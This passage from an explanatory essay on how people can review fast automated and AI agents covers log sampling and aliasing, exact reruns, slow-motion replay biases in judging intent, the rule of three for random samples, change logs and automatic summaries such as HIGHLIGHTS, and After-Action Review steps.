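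Fast traders may still make such events worse. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025) found no evidence in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events* that these firms trigger the shocks, but found that they add to the imbalance once a shock begins. They warn that the results depend on how researchers pick out the events. An FCA research note on UK shares found that the firms driving the price were mostly hybrids, which mainly trade for clients but may use similar technology.

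Johnson and colleagues were right that no person could step in during these events, but their evidence doesn't show that interacting programs cause most of them. Testing that claim requires records of who sent each order, what type it was, and what else was in the order book. Price records alone aren't enough, however finely they are time-stamped.

### Fast swings that look slow

A log can hold every trade because trades are separate events. A temperature or a magnetic field changes continuously, so a log can hold only samples of it. Samples taken too far apart mislead the reader, just as checking a dial too rarely does. Engineers call this error aliasing.

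Suppose a controller swings a valve between fully open and fully closed nine times a second, and a logger records its position ten times a second.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open (%) | 100 | 90 | 65 | 35 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 35 | 65 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose an AI controller swings a valve back and forth nine times a second, and a logger records the valve's position ten times a second. The valve completes nine-tenths of a swing between samples, so each sample shows it slightly earlier in its swing than the last. The log therefore appears to show one smooth swing a second. A reviewer relying on the log would approve of the controller, even though the rapid swinging is wearing out the valve.

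If the true frequency is f and the logger takes s samples a second, the apparent frequency is

|f − ks|

where k is the whole number that makes the result smallest. Here it is |9 − 10|, or one swing a second. At exactly ten swings a second, the log would show a valve that never moved. An oscillation of 4,990 cycles a second, sampled 1,000 times a second, would appear as one of 10.

No later analysis of these samples can correct the error, because swings of 1, 9, 11 or 19 a second would all produce the same values. As with Senders's dials, more than two samples are needed for every swing. Engineers often filter out oscillations that are too fast for the sampling rate, which prevents false slow swings but also hides the fast ones. If storage is short, the logger can measure the valve's position continuously and save only the highest and lowest values from each tenth of a second. Those would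 be close to 100% and 0% every time, so the reviewer would know at once that something was wrong.

### A plasma judged after each run

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) shows how people can judge a fast physical agent from such measurements. It describes a neural network that controls a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds a hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The network learned in a simulator and then ran a real tokamak in Lausanne, setting the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. In one test it held two separate plasmas in the machine for 200 milliseconds, which took 2,000 decisions.

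The network received 92 magnetic measurements at each step, including the fields around the plasma and the currents in the coils. Recording these and the 19 voltages at 4 bytes each produces about 4.4 megabytes of data a second, so a complete log of a run is easy to keep.

The researchers could judge a run afterward without checking each voltage. They used a physics program to reconstruct the plasma's shape and position from the magnetic measurements, then compared the results with the targets to see how far the plasma's edge had strayed and when. However, the controller and the reconstruction both relied on magnetic sensors, so a faulty sensor could in principle have caused errors in both. Pictures from a camera inside the machine provided a cruder but more independent check.

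Tracey, Michi and colleagues improved the method in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023). They reduced errors in the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, and tests on the real machine supported the results. They also reduced a persistent error in the plasma's current. A reviewer can find a persistent error by averaging over a whole run, even if it is too small to notice in any single decision.

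### Videos, logs and exact reruns

A video is easy for reviewers to follow, but it captures only what a camera or screen showed, and at 60 frames a second its frames are almost 17 milliseconds apart. A log can record events at much shorter intervals, and software can search it, count its entries or turn them into new pictures. But it may lack the data needed to answer a question that a reviewer thinks of later.

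An exact rerun reproduces the agent's behavior step for step, so people can pause it anywhere and inspect internal values that no one saved. StarCraft replays work this way. The file contains the players' commands and the game recomputes everything else, so an old replay needs the matching version of the game.

To rerun an agent exactly, engineers need the same program, the same starting state and the same inputs in the same order. If the agent makes random choices, they also need the random numbers or the seed that generated them. If its behavior depends on timing, as when two parts of the program race to update the same value, they also need to reproduce the timing.

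Even the arithmetic can differ when an agent is rerun. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chips that do many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time. The difference is usually harmless, but if an agent rates two actions almost equally, it can change which one the agent chooses, and everything after that may change too. Reviewers should therefore compare the rerun's actions with the original log and trust the rerun only up to the first mismatch.

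An exact rerun is impossible if an input is missing or if the agent relied on an outside service that has since changed, such as a language model that its provider has updated or withdrawn. Most of the world around an agent can't be rerun either. The fusion network keeps no memory from one step to the next, so engineers can recompute its voltages from the recorded measurements, but the plasma will never behave in exactly the same way again. Similarly, a firm can run its trading program on yesterday's prices but can't make the other traders repeat what they did.

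To learn what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, reviewers can change one price in the recording and see what the agent does next. But once it places an order that it didn't place originally, the rest of the recorded prices no longer apply, because other traders might have responded to that order. Reviewers then need a simulation of the market, and their conclusions depend on how accurate it is.

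## Playing the recording back in slow motion

If a record is detailed enough, reviewers can replay a fast agent's behavior at a speed they can follow. The slowdown factor is the playback duration divided by the real duration, so a clip at quarter speed has a factor of 4. Reviewers can work out the factor they need with one division:

k = T / t

T is the time a person needs to perceive an event, and t is the time the event took. T doesn't have to include time for a decision, because a reviewer can pause the replay and think.

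### How slow is slow enough

Suppose an event lasted 2 milliseconds. A person needs about 250 milliseconds to recognize it, so the recording has to play 125 times slower (250 / 2). Other questions about the same stretch of behavior need different slowdown factors.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Time needed | Slowdown factor | Time to watch an hour of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two events 2 ms apart came first | 20 ms | 10 | 10 hours |
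| What happened in a 2 ms event | 250 ms | 125 | 125 hours |
| What happened in each of two events 2 ms apart | 500 ms | 250 | 250 hours |

The last row allows half a second for the attentional blink to pass. Slowed by a factor of 125, an hour of behavior would take nearly 16 eight-hour working days to watch, so slow motion is practical only for selected moments. If the hour contains 100 such events, and the reviewer watches each one with 10 milliseconds on either side, the replay covers 2.2 seconds of behavior and lasts about four and a half minutes.

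A narrower question can also save time. In the oil trade, Coscia's program cancelled its three large sell orders 4 milliseconds apart. To see three separate cancellations, a reviewer has to slow the recording by a factor of about 63, which stretches 4 milliseconds to 250 and the whole 609-millisecond cycle to 38 seconds. The first cancellation came 23 milliseconds after the small buy order finished trading. A reviewer who only wants to see that the sell orders disappeared after that trade can slow the recording by a factor of 11, and the cycle then takes less than 7 seconds.

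Slowing a replay adds no detail. An ordinary video has one frame every 17 milliseconds, so a 2-millisecond event can fall between two frames. Slowed down 125 times, each frame would stay on screen for about two seconds. Some playback software fills the gaps between frames with invented ones, and a reviewer could mistake the movement in them for the agent's own.

Reviewers can also step from one event to the next, as readers of the FCA's slides do. This makes the order of events clear but hides how much time passed between them. If a reviewer spends two seconds on each step, a gap of 4 milliseconds is slowed by a factor of 500 and a gap of 127 milliseconds by a factor of about 16, so both seem equally long.

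### Slowing the agent instead of the recording

A replay can't change what the agent did, but slowing down a running agent can.

Slowing down a simulation can change an agent's behavior if the agent doesn't slow down with it. Many simulators wait for the agent's action before computing the next time step, so an hour's pause between steps has no effect. But some agents have to act within a fixed amount of real time. Suppose a game-playing program has 50 milliseconds per move and examines a million positions a second, or 50,000 per move. If the game runs at quarter speed and the program doesn't, it can examine 200,000 positions and may well find a better move. The reviewer would then be judging a stronger player than the one in normal use. To check for this, engineers can run the simulation at both speeds from the same starting state and look for the first action that differs.

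Physical systems are harder to slow down because gravity and the laws of motion stay the same. If the fusion controller in Lausanne ran 125 times more slowly, it would make 80 decisions a second instead of 10,000, and it would almost certainly lose control of the plasma, which would still move at full speed. A robot arm can move at quarter speed, but its accelerations are then only a sixteenth as large, so it might safely carry a full cup that it would spill at normal speed. A slow run can show whether the arm's path is clear of obstacles, but not how the arm handles the cup at full speed.

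Reviewers therefore have to slow down the recordings of most fast agents, which can change how people judge the same behavior.

### A shooting and a tackle

Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, tested whether slow motion makes an action look more deliberate. They ran eight experiments with 4,347 participants in all, using broadcast replays of violent contact in American football and security footage of a murder, in which a gunman shot a police officer during a robbery in Philadelphia. In one experiment, according to Business Insider's *Juries are more likely to convict people if they watch slow-motion video*, one group saw the shooting at normal speed and another saw it slowed by a factor of 2.25. The slow-motion group was more likely to think the gunman had planned to shoot.

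The researchers then simulated 1,000 twelve-person juries for each speed. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have been unanimous for conviction before any discussion at normal speed, compared with 150 in slow motion. A modest change in individual opinion can produce a difference this large because all twelve jurors must agree. If jurors are independent and each is ready to convict with probability p, all twelve are ready to convict with probability p¹². Setting p¹² to 0.039 and 0.15 gives a p of about 0.76 at normal speed and 0.85 in slow motion, so slow motion may have changed the minds of roughly nine viewers in a hundred.

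Caruso and colleagues think that slow motion makes people feel the actor had more time to act. Viewers still had some of this feeling when they were told how much time had really passed. Showing people both speeds also reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

In the football experiment, participants watched a player make a banned helmet-to-helmet tackle. Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* reports that people who saw the tackle in slow motion thought the tackler was trying harder to hit the other player's helmet, had more of a plan to do so and had more opportunity to avoid it.

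### Two studies of football referees

The participants in those experiments were not trained to judge tackles. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) tested 88 elite soccer referees from five European countries. The referees watched 60 tackles from international matches once each, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. After each tackle, they had ten seconds to decide whether it was a foul and whether it deserved no card, a yellow card (a caution) or a red card (a sending-off). Former international referees had agreed on a reference decision for each tackle.

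The referees matched the reference decision in 63% of slow clips and 61% of normal ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But their decisions were harsher in slow motion. In the statistical model that Spitz and colleagues fitted, slow motion multiplied the odds of a more severe decision by e^0.90, or about 2.5. For an average referee watching an average yellow-card tackle, their coefficients give these probabilities:

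| Decision | Normal speed | Quarter speed |
|---|---|---|
| No card | 13% | 6% |
| Yellow card (the reference decision) | 81% | 81% |
| Red card | 6% | 13% |

Slow motion replaces referees' lenient errors with harsh ones, so the share of correct decisions stays the same. Anyone who checked only the referees' accuracy would miss the change.

Mather and Breivik (2020) reached a different result in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?* They tested 80 of the 100 officials who run matches in England's top two divisions, using 60 incidents from foreign leagues. The referee on the field had treated 20 of these as simple fouls, 20 as yellow-card offenses and 20 as red-card offenses. Each official saw every incident twice in a row, either twice at normal speed, twice at quarter speed, or once at each speed in either order. The officials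 then rated how heavy the contact was, said whether it was deliberate and chose a penalty.

The officials called the contact deliberate in 53.8% of judgments after two slow clips and 56.3% after two normal ones. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to the one Caruso and colleagues had found. In slow motion, however, the officials judged yellow-card incidents less severely and red-card incidents more severely, which made the two kinds easier to tell apart. The order of the speeds made almost no difference, except that contact seemed heavier when the slow clip came first.

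### Why the results differ

Expertise may explain why the officials in Mather and Breivik's study resisted a bias that affected ordinary viewers, but it can't explain why they differed from the referees in Spitz and colleagues' study, who were also elite.

The choice of incidents may matter more. With thousands of participants, Caruso and colleagues could measure the effect of slow motion on a shooting and a tackle quite precisely, but not its effect on other footage. Both clips showed serious violence, and Mather and Breivik's officials also judged the most serious incidents more harshly in slow motion. Mather and Breivik might have reported that slow motion makes judgments harsher if they had tested only red-card incidents, or more lenient if they had tested only yellow-card incidents. However, the seriousness of the incidents doesn't explain why the two referee studies disagree, because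 Spitz and colleagues found harsher decisions in slow motion regardless of how serious the tackle was.

Those two studies also edited their clips differently. Spitz and colleagues showed the same action at both speeds, so a slow clip lasted about 12 seconds and a normal one about 3. Mather and Breivik made every clip 6 seconds long, so their slow clips covered only 1.5 seconds of play around the moment of contact. Their officials saw less of the build-up in slow motion, which could have changed their decisions as much as the speed did.

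The studies also asked different questions. Spitz and colleagues asked referees to choose a penalty and did not ask about intent, although they expected referees to infer more intent from a slow clip. Mather and Breivik asked for a yes-or-no answer on whether the contact was deliberate. A small change in someone's impression might not change a yes-or-no answer, but it would show up on a finer scale, such as the 0-to-100 scale Caruso and colleagues used for the helmet tackle.

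*Slow motion in films and video clips* cites an analysis of a case where slow motion appears to have had the opposite effect, the trial of the police officers who beat Rodney King, a Black motorist, in Los Angeles. In slowed footage, the beating looked less harmful and King looked more active.

Nobody knows what the players in these clips intended, so a difference in judgments between speeds doesn't show which speed is misleading. *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) suggests that people may see too little intent at normal speed and too much in slow motion.

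### Telling viewers the speed

Hüttner and colleagues tested printing the slowdown factor on the video as a simple remedy. Participants watched four basketball fouls at normal speed and slowed by factors of 2 and 4, and rated how intentional each foul was from 0 to 10. Only some saw the printed factor. In the full sample of 102 people, those who saw it gave lower ratings overall, but their ratings rose with the slowdown factor as much as everyone else's.

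The rise in ratings came between factors of 2 and 4, and ratings at a factor of 2 did not differ significantly from those at normal speed. Participants recognized more fouls at a factor of 2 than at normal speed, but slowing the clips further to a factor of 4 brought no significant gain. In this experiment, a small slowdown gave people most of the benefit without a measurable bias. The study used only four clips, so a factor of 2 can't be assumed safe for other material, but the result is a good reason to slow a clip no more than is needed to answer the question.

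People may still feel that an action took a long time even when they know the playback speed, because they don't seem to calculate the real duration. Steinhof, Schroeger and colleagues (2025), in *Time and video speed perception*, showed 177 people short clips of a woman rolling dice, pouring tea and lighting candles. When the clips were slowed by a factor of 2.3, viewers overestimated how long the action had really taken by 34% when they answered in seconds, and by 14% when they held down a key for the same length of time. They also misjudged the speed and the length of the clip, but those two errors largely cancelled out, so viewers would have come close to the right answer if they had combined the two estimates.

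### Getting used to slow motion

Watching slow motion also changes how later clips look. Mather, Sharman and Parsons (2017), in *Visual adaptation alters the apparent speed of real-world actions*, showed people 30 seconds of walkers or runners at about half speed. Afterwards, clips at normal speed looked too fast, and they looked natural only when slowed down. After 30 seconds of fast-forward, normal speed looked too slow, much as 50 kilometers an hour feels slow to a driver who has just left a highway.

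Mather and Breivik report that this adaptation can make normal action look up to 30% faster, while slow motion starts to look fairly normal. That may be why an actor in slow motion seems to have plenty of time, since the viewer sees an ordinary movement that lasts longer.

Only five people took part in each experiment, and at least one of them was an author. But the effect appeared repeatedly, even when the researchers shuffled the rows or columns of the picture so that no one could recognize a person in it. The effect was smaller with these scrambled videos and seemed to come from the rate of flicker. A moving chart of an agent's actions also flickers, so it might have a similar effect on a reviewer.

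The University of Lincoln's *Caruso, Burns & Converse (2016)*, a comment on the courtroom findings, recommends keeping slow-motion viewing as short as possible and avoiding repeats. Reviewers may find this advice hard to apply because they often need to see a complicated event several times. But they can take breaks between viewings and avoid judging normal-speed footage right after a long slow-motion clip.

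### Football's rule for mixing speeds

Under the *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, which writes the laws of soccer, officials who check major decisions on video should generally use slow motion only for facts, such as where an offense took place, where contact occurred or whether the ball had left the field. They should use normal speed to judge the intensity of an offense or to decide whether a handball was an offense at all.

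The case for slow motion is stronger for judging facts than for judging intent. Spitz and colleagues cite their own earlier experiment, in which slow motion helped referees decide whether a foul had occurred, especially at corner kicks, where many players are in contact, but didn't help them choose the right card. Playing footage too fast can hurt factual judgments. In *Influence of Video Speeds on Visual Behavior and Decision-Making*, Luis Del Campo and Morenas Martín (2020) found that ten amateur assistant referees made fewer correct offside decisions at triple speed than at normal speed, mostly because they missed offenses. A reviewer who speeds up a replay to save time may miss things in the same way.

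Mather and Breivik think that football could relax its rule, since slow motion helped their officials distinguish moderate offenses from severe ones. But as long as the two referee studies conflict, the cautious rule seems reasonable, and it has little downside because normal-speed footage is always available. In 2026 IFAB agreed to review the whole protocol after ten years of use (*Circular no. 32*, 2026). *Circular no. 34*, issued after that summer's World Cup, describes the review as unfinished.

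Reviewers of a fast agent can apply only half of this rule. They can establish facts in slow motion, but they can't judge a 2-millisecond event at normal speed because they would see nothing useful. They need another way to correct for the impression that slow motion gives.

### When a program seems to hesitate

The actors in these studies of intent were people, so the results may not apply to AI agents. Viewers might attribute less intent to a program from the start. They might also be worse at judging its pace, because they have no experience of moving as it does. *Speed Biases With Real-Life Video Clips* (Rossi, Montanaro and de'Sperati, 2018) found that people underestimated the speed of video clips by 32% on average when the clips showed only physical motion, and by 2% when the camera was moving through a scene. This is indirect evidence, since the experiment tested judgments of speed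 and not intent, but it suggests that errors about timing depend heavily on what is moving.

If the effect carries over, a slowed agent could easily seem to deliberate. Slowed by a factor of 125, the 23 milliseconds between the oil program's small purchase and its first cancellation last almost three seconds. A person who waited that long would seem to be checking the result and then deciding what to do. But the program was applying a rule that someone had written in advance, and part of the delay may have been the time messages took to travel.

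The fusion controller could mislead a viewer in a similar way. It makes 20 decisions in 2 milliseconds, which last a quarter of a second when the recording is slowed by a factor of 125. If the plasma drifted and the controller smoothly brought it back, the controller might seem to notice its mistake and change its mind. But a network without memory can't form a plan at one step and carry it out later.

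Viewers can also make the opposite error and assume that an agent had no time to compare alternatives because a gap lasted only 23 milliseconds. The game-playing program described above could examine 23,000 positions in that time. Neither the real duration nor the slowed one is a good guide to how much an agent considered, so reviewers need a log of how many decisions it made and how many options it examined.

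### A procedure for reviewers

The following steps adapt football's rule to agents that no one can watch at normal speed.

1. **Write down the question before playing anything.** Separate questions of fact, such as which order came first, from questions about purpose or care.
2. **Choose the smallest factor that answers the factual question.** Base it on the shortest gap that matters, and check that the record has enough detail to support it.
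3. **Include the build-up.** Watch the whole episode at a lower factor first, then slow down the moment in question. Mather and Breivik's results suggest that the order matters little, but starting with the faster version limits adaptation.
4. **Keep the real time on the screen.** Show the slowdown factor, a clock in milliseconds and a count of the agent's decisions. The first two may reduce the bias but won't remove it, and no one in these studies tested the third.
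5. **Record the facts before discussing intent.** Check them against the log, especially the order of events and the length of any gap that looked like a pause.
6. **Judge purpose without relying on the replay.** Use the agent's rules, if it has any, the information it had at the time and its behavior in similar cases. If the decision is important, give a second reviewer a written timeline instead of the slow clip. If the two disagree about intent, the replay may be the reason.

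In the oil trade, a reviewer could use slow motion to establish that the large sell orders disappeared after the small buy order had traded. Whether anyone meant the large orders to deceive is a question about Coscia, not the program. The program's cancellation rules and its thousands of other orders are better evidence of his intent than the replay.

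## Choosing which moments to review and finding the faults in them

A careful review of one episode takes minutes, and a fast agent can produce thousands of episodes in a day, so nobody can watch them all in slow motion. A person or a program has to choose what reviewers see, and that choice limits what they can conclude.

Reviewers who choose for themselves which moments to examine tend to notice fighting more readily than quieter events. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) asked ten pairs of StarCraft II players to review a 16-minute game and write down the decisions that were critical to its outcome. The pairs believed that one side was an AI, although both were human professionals. They could pause, rewind and change the speed, and they took between 1.3 and 3.8 times the length of the game. Eight pairs noted new bases as critical,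 but only one of them noted all eight that were built. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the omissions to distractions, eight of which were fights or troops that might be about to fight. Pairs also noted scouting early in the game but mostly stopped noting it once the fighting began, although the scouting continued.

Reviewers who browsed a trading record this way would probably look first at the crashes and big losses. They could easily miss Coscia's program, which made a few hundred dollars at a time.

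The table compares three more systematic ways to choose.

| Method | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample: every episode has an equal chance of selection | An estimate of how often faults occur | A search for rare faults, which it will probably miss |
| Triggered sample: a program picks episodes that meet a condition, such as a large loss | A search for faults of a known kind | An estimate of how often faults occur, or a search for faults outside the condition |
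| Automatic summary: a program picks a few moments to represent the agent | A quick impression of what the agent can do | An estimate of how often faults occur, or a judgment of behavior the program leaves out |

### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose a reviewer checks n randomly chosen episodes and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all the agent's episodes is faulty, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high value of p would make a clean sample very unlikely, so the reviewer can rule out any p that gives it a probability below 5%. The highest value that remains is the solution of

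(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to an agent that produces 100,000 episodes a day and a reviewer who spends two minutes on each episode.

| Clean episodes | Highest plausible fault rate | Faulty episodes a day at that rate | Reviewing time |
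|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 | 1 hour |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 hours |

The bound depends on how many episodes the reviewer checks, not on their share of the total. Three hundred clean episodes support the same 1% bound whether the agent produced 100,000 episodes or 100 million. The reviewer therefore doesn't need to check more episodes as the total grows, but a 1% bound on 100 million episodes still allows up to a million faulty ones.

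The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognizes every fault. If reviewers catch only a share h of the faults they see, the bound rises to

p ≈ 3 / (hn)

A reviewer who notices half of all faults and finds none in 300 episodes can rule out only fault rates above 2%. Estimating the share of faults that reviewers notice requires testing them, for example by placing known errors in the material (seeded faults).

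Drawing at random from a numbered list of episodes gives each episode the same chance of being reviewed. Choosing random times on a clock would favor long episodes, because a random instant is ten times as likely to fall within a ten-second episode as within a one-second episode. Ten consecutive episodes shouldn't count as ten separate draws, because a fault that lasts a few seconds could affect all of them or none. A clean sample from a calm week doesn't show how the AI would behave in a market crash, so a reviewer who wants a 1% bound on the fault rate for both calm and turbulent periods needs 300 clean episodes from each.

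### Looking where a detector points

Random samples are a poor way to find rare faults. In the earlier example of an alert system, one second in 10,000 contained a fault, so a random sample of 300 seconds would have only a 3% chance of including one.

Only about 1% of the detector's alerts marked real faults, which made it a bad live alarm. But 300 seconds chosen from its alerts would contain about three faults, roughly a hundred times as many as 300 seconds chosen at random. A reviewer with no deadline has time to look through the 297 false alerts to find them.

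Those three faults don't show that 1% of the agent's behavior is faulty, because the detector chose those seconds for looking suspicious. A clean set of alerts also wouldn't rule out faults that the detector wasn't built to notice. Reviewers can cover part of this gap by also checking a random sample of the seconds the detector ignored. If a sample of 300 seconds contains no faults, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the fault rate among ignored seconds. That bound is loose, but it applies to every kind of fault the reviewers can recognize, including kinds nobody expected.

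### Instant replay against a change log

Once reviewers have a stretch of behavior to examine, they still have to find what changed in it. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) tested how well playing it back works for this. They gave 35 members of the public a simulated naval display with about 50 aircraft moving slowly across a map. Participants had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft coming within 50 miles of their ship, dropping suddenly or turning toward it. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 such changes.

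Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving. When the screen came back on, participants had to catch up on what they had missed. Each participant used one of five tools for all three scenarios.

| Tool | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | A map, with details of any aircraft the participant selected | Slow, with many misses |
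| Plain replay | A button that replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | Slower than no aid, with many misses |
| Marked replay | The same replay, with a red triangle and a sound at each change | Fewer misses than with plain replay or no aid |
| Markers alone | Triangles and sounds without a replay; each triangle stayed until the participant reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors |
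| Change log | A table of the time, aircraft and type of each change, linked to the map | Fastest, with no misses and the fewest errors |

People with the change log took an average of 10 seconds to respond to a change that happened during an interruption, compared with 23 seconds for people with no aid and 32 seconds for people with plain replay. People with plain replay also missed about half of those changes.

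The tools differed more on the harder changes. Participants could tell from the current map that an aircraft just inside the 50-mile ring had just crossed it, but the map gave no similar clue that an aircraft had dropped in altitude. Participants who had only markers knew which aircraft had changed but often had to guess how, which explains their errors.

Replayed at 20 times normal speed, a two-minute interruption lasts six seconds and contains five or six changes. Someone watching has to spot about one change a second among 50 moving aircraft without knowing where to look. Watching also takes time they could have spent checking the current map.

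Participants kept using replay, however. They used the plain version 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, although each scenario had only five interruptions. Those with the marked version used replay even more. St. John and colleagues blame "naïve realism", a belief that the most realistic display must be the most useful, combined with overconfidence in one's own powers of observation.

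These results are limited because Smallman had invented the change log and the replay was sped up. Reviewers of a fast agent would slow their replay down and have more time for each change, but they would still have to look at the right object at the right moment.

A bigger concern is that the log listed exactly the changes participants had to report, so they could largely copy the answers from it. The experimenters had already decided which changes mattered and built software that detected them without error. Reviewers looking for an unforeseen fault don't have such a list. If their log includes only known types of change, it may omit the fault, and if it includes everything, an agent that acts 100,000 times a second will add 100,000 lines a second. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for using a log to find known kinds of events, but weaker evidence for using one to discover new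 kinds.

A log can also show people which moments of a replay to look at, and the replay then shows what the situation was. *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Scott, Mercier and colleagues, 2006) tested this with nine students who supervised four simulated drones. One group had a timeline with an icon for each event, and could click an icon to see the map as it had looked at that moment. A second group could also replay any part of the timeline at about ten times normal speed. A third group had neither tool.

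Students with a timeline reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without one. In complex decisions, students who jumped between icons tended to recover faster than those who could play an animation, probably because animations include the uneventful stretches between events. With only nine students in three groups, these differences are suggestive. Scott and colleagues call an improvement in the accuracy of simple decisions significant, but its p-value of 0.102 was slightly above even their lenient threshold of 0.1.

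Several students found the timeline cluttered and relied mostly on the icons for targets and threats. Scott and colleagues recommend showing only events relevant to the task. For a reviewer looking for unknown faults, hiding the other events behind a filter would be safer than leaving them out of the record.

### Letting the agent's own estimates choose the clips

Many learned agents keep an estimate of how well each possible action would turn out. A program can use these estimates to decide which moments are worth watching. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, define the importance of a state, meaning the situation the agent faces at one time step, as

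I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and then behaves as usual. Importance is therefore the gap in estimated reward between the best and worst available actions. A wrong turn in a city grid may delay a driver by a few seconds, while a missed highway exit may delay them by half an hour, so the exit is the more important state.

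The table gives invented values for three states in the game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects pellets and avoids ghosts. A power pellet lets the player eat ghosts for a short time.

| State | Left | Right | Up | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with no ghosts nearby | 410 | 400 | 405 | 10 |
| Ghost one step to the right | 380 | 20 | 350 | 360 |
| Power pellet one step to the left | 700 | 480 | 470 | 230 |

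A summary with room for two clips would show the ghost and the power pellet and leave out the corridor.

The HIGHLIGHTS program ran the game 50 times and calculated the importance of each state as it came up. It kept a list of the five most important states so far, replacing the lowest-scoring one whenever a new state scored higher. It saved a clip of 40 consecutive states around each state on the list, including the 10 that came after it. After choosing a state, it skipped the next 50 so that the clips wouldn't overlap.

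Amir and Amir then showed people summaries of several Pac-Man agents of different ability and asked which they would choose to play for them. People were significantly more likely to choose the better agent after watching HIGHLIGHTS clips than after watching random clips or the first clips from the game, and they found the HIGHLIGHTS clips more helpful. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, improved their choices further by avoiding near-duplicates. It compares each new state with the most similar one already on the list and replaces that one if the new state is more important.

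These summaries are short enough to use with a fast agent. Five clips of 40 states contain 200 states, which an agent with a one-millisecond time step gets through in a fifth of a second. At 250 milliseconds per state, a reviewer could watch all five clips in 50 seconds. But each clip would cover only 40 milliseconds of behavior, too little to show all of a fault that developed over a full second.

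### How a summary can mislead

The most serious weakness for oversight is that a state's importance depends on the agent's own value estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose an agent has never learned that ghosts are dangerous. With a ghost one step to the right, it might value the three actions at 400, 410 and 405. The importance of that state would be 10, the same as for an empty corridor, so the summary would leave out the moment when the agent walks into the ghost. Reviewers therefore also need some clips chosen by outcome, such as every lost life.

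A single terrible option that the agent would never take can also make a state look important. A car on a bridge can always steer into the river, so every second on an empty bridge could rank above a difficult merge elsewhere. Amir and Amir acknowledge a related problem, which is that their measure is sensitive to the number of available actions.

Summaries can also hide differences between agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents may act alike in the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects, and so produce similar summaries, even if one is much better overall. It proposes looking for states where the two agents disagree. This would suit a reviewer deciding whether a new version of an agent is safe to use, because the reviewer can compare it with the old version.

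Some agents have no action values to compare. Coscia's program followed human-written rules, and agents built on language models don't usually calculate a value for every possible action. Reviewers of such agents need another measure of importance, such as the amount of money at stake.

A more recent approach replaces the clips with text. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, argue that video summaries leave too much to the viewer, who sees only a few examples and has to work out the pattern. Their system runs an agent for 50 episodes, uses fixed rules to translate each observation and action into a sentence, and gives the whole account to a language model, which writes a summary. They tested it on seven agents in simple grid worlds, with tasks such as unlocking a door and crossing a room full of moving obstacles.

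The summaries largely agreed with those of six experts and contained no significant fabrications. People preferred them to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos and were at least as good at identifying the agent from a summary as from a video. According to one summary, an agent avoided obstacles well in the open but took needless turns when the obstacles were close together, which would be hard to learn from five clips.

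Text also makes some claims easy to check. A summary of the door-unlocking agent put its typical episode at 15 to 25 steps, and the actual average over 500 episodes was 20.25. But a fast agent can take 1,000 steps in one second, which is only about 50 episodes of that length. To summarize a day of its behavior, a program would first have to select from the record or condense it, which raises the sampling problems described above. The summary also can't include anything that the translation rules leave out.

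### The steps of After-Action Review for AI

Reviewers can look at the right moments and still miss the faults in them. The US Army developed the After-Action Review in the 1970s as a structured way for soldiers to discuss a training exercise, and hospitals and fire services later adopted it. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapts it for a person assessing an AI agent. The table lists the seven steps of AAR/AI and shows how a reviewer might apply them to one cycle of the oil trade. Steps 3 to 6 repeat for every decision under review.

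| Step | Question | Example from the oil trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | How will we do this evaluation? | Review one 609-millisecond cycle from the log |
| 2. Explain the objectives | What is the agent trying to achieve? | Buy oil and sell it for slightly more |
| 3. Review the intention | What should happen next? | Pause at 234 milliseconds: the large sell orders should stay in force |
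| 4. Identify what happened | What did the agent do? | It cancelled all three within 31 milliseconds |
| 5. Examine why | Why did it do that? | A rule cancels large orders once the small order has traded |
| 6. Learn from the decision | Would you let the agent decide this for you? What would you change? | No; remove the rule |
| 7. Learn from the whole review | What went well or badly, and what should change? | Check whether other cycles follow the same pattern |

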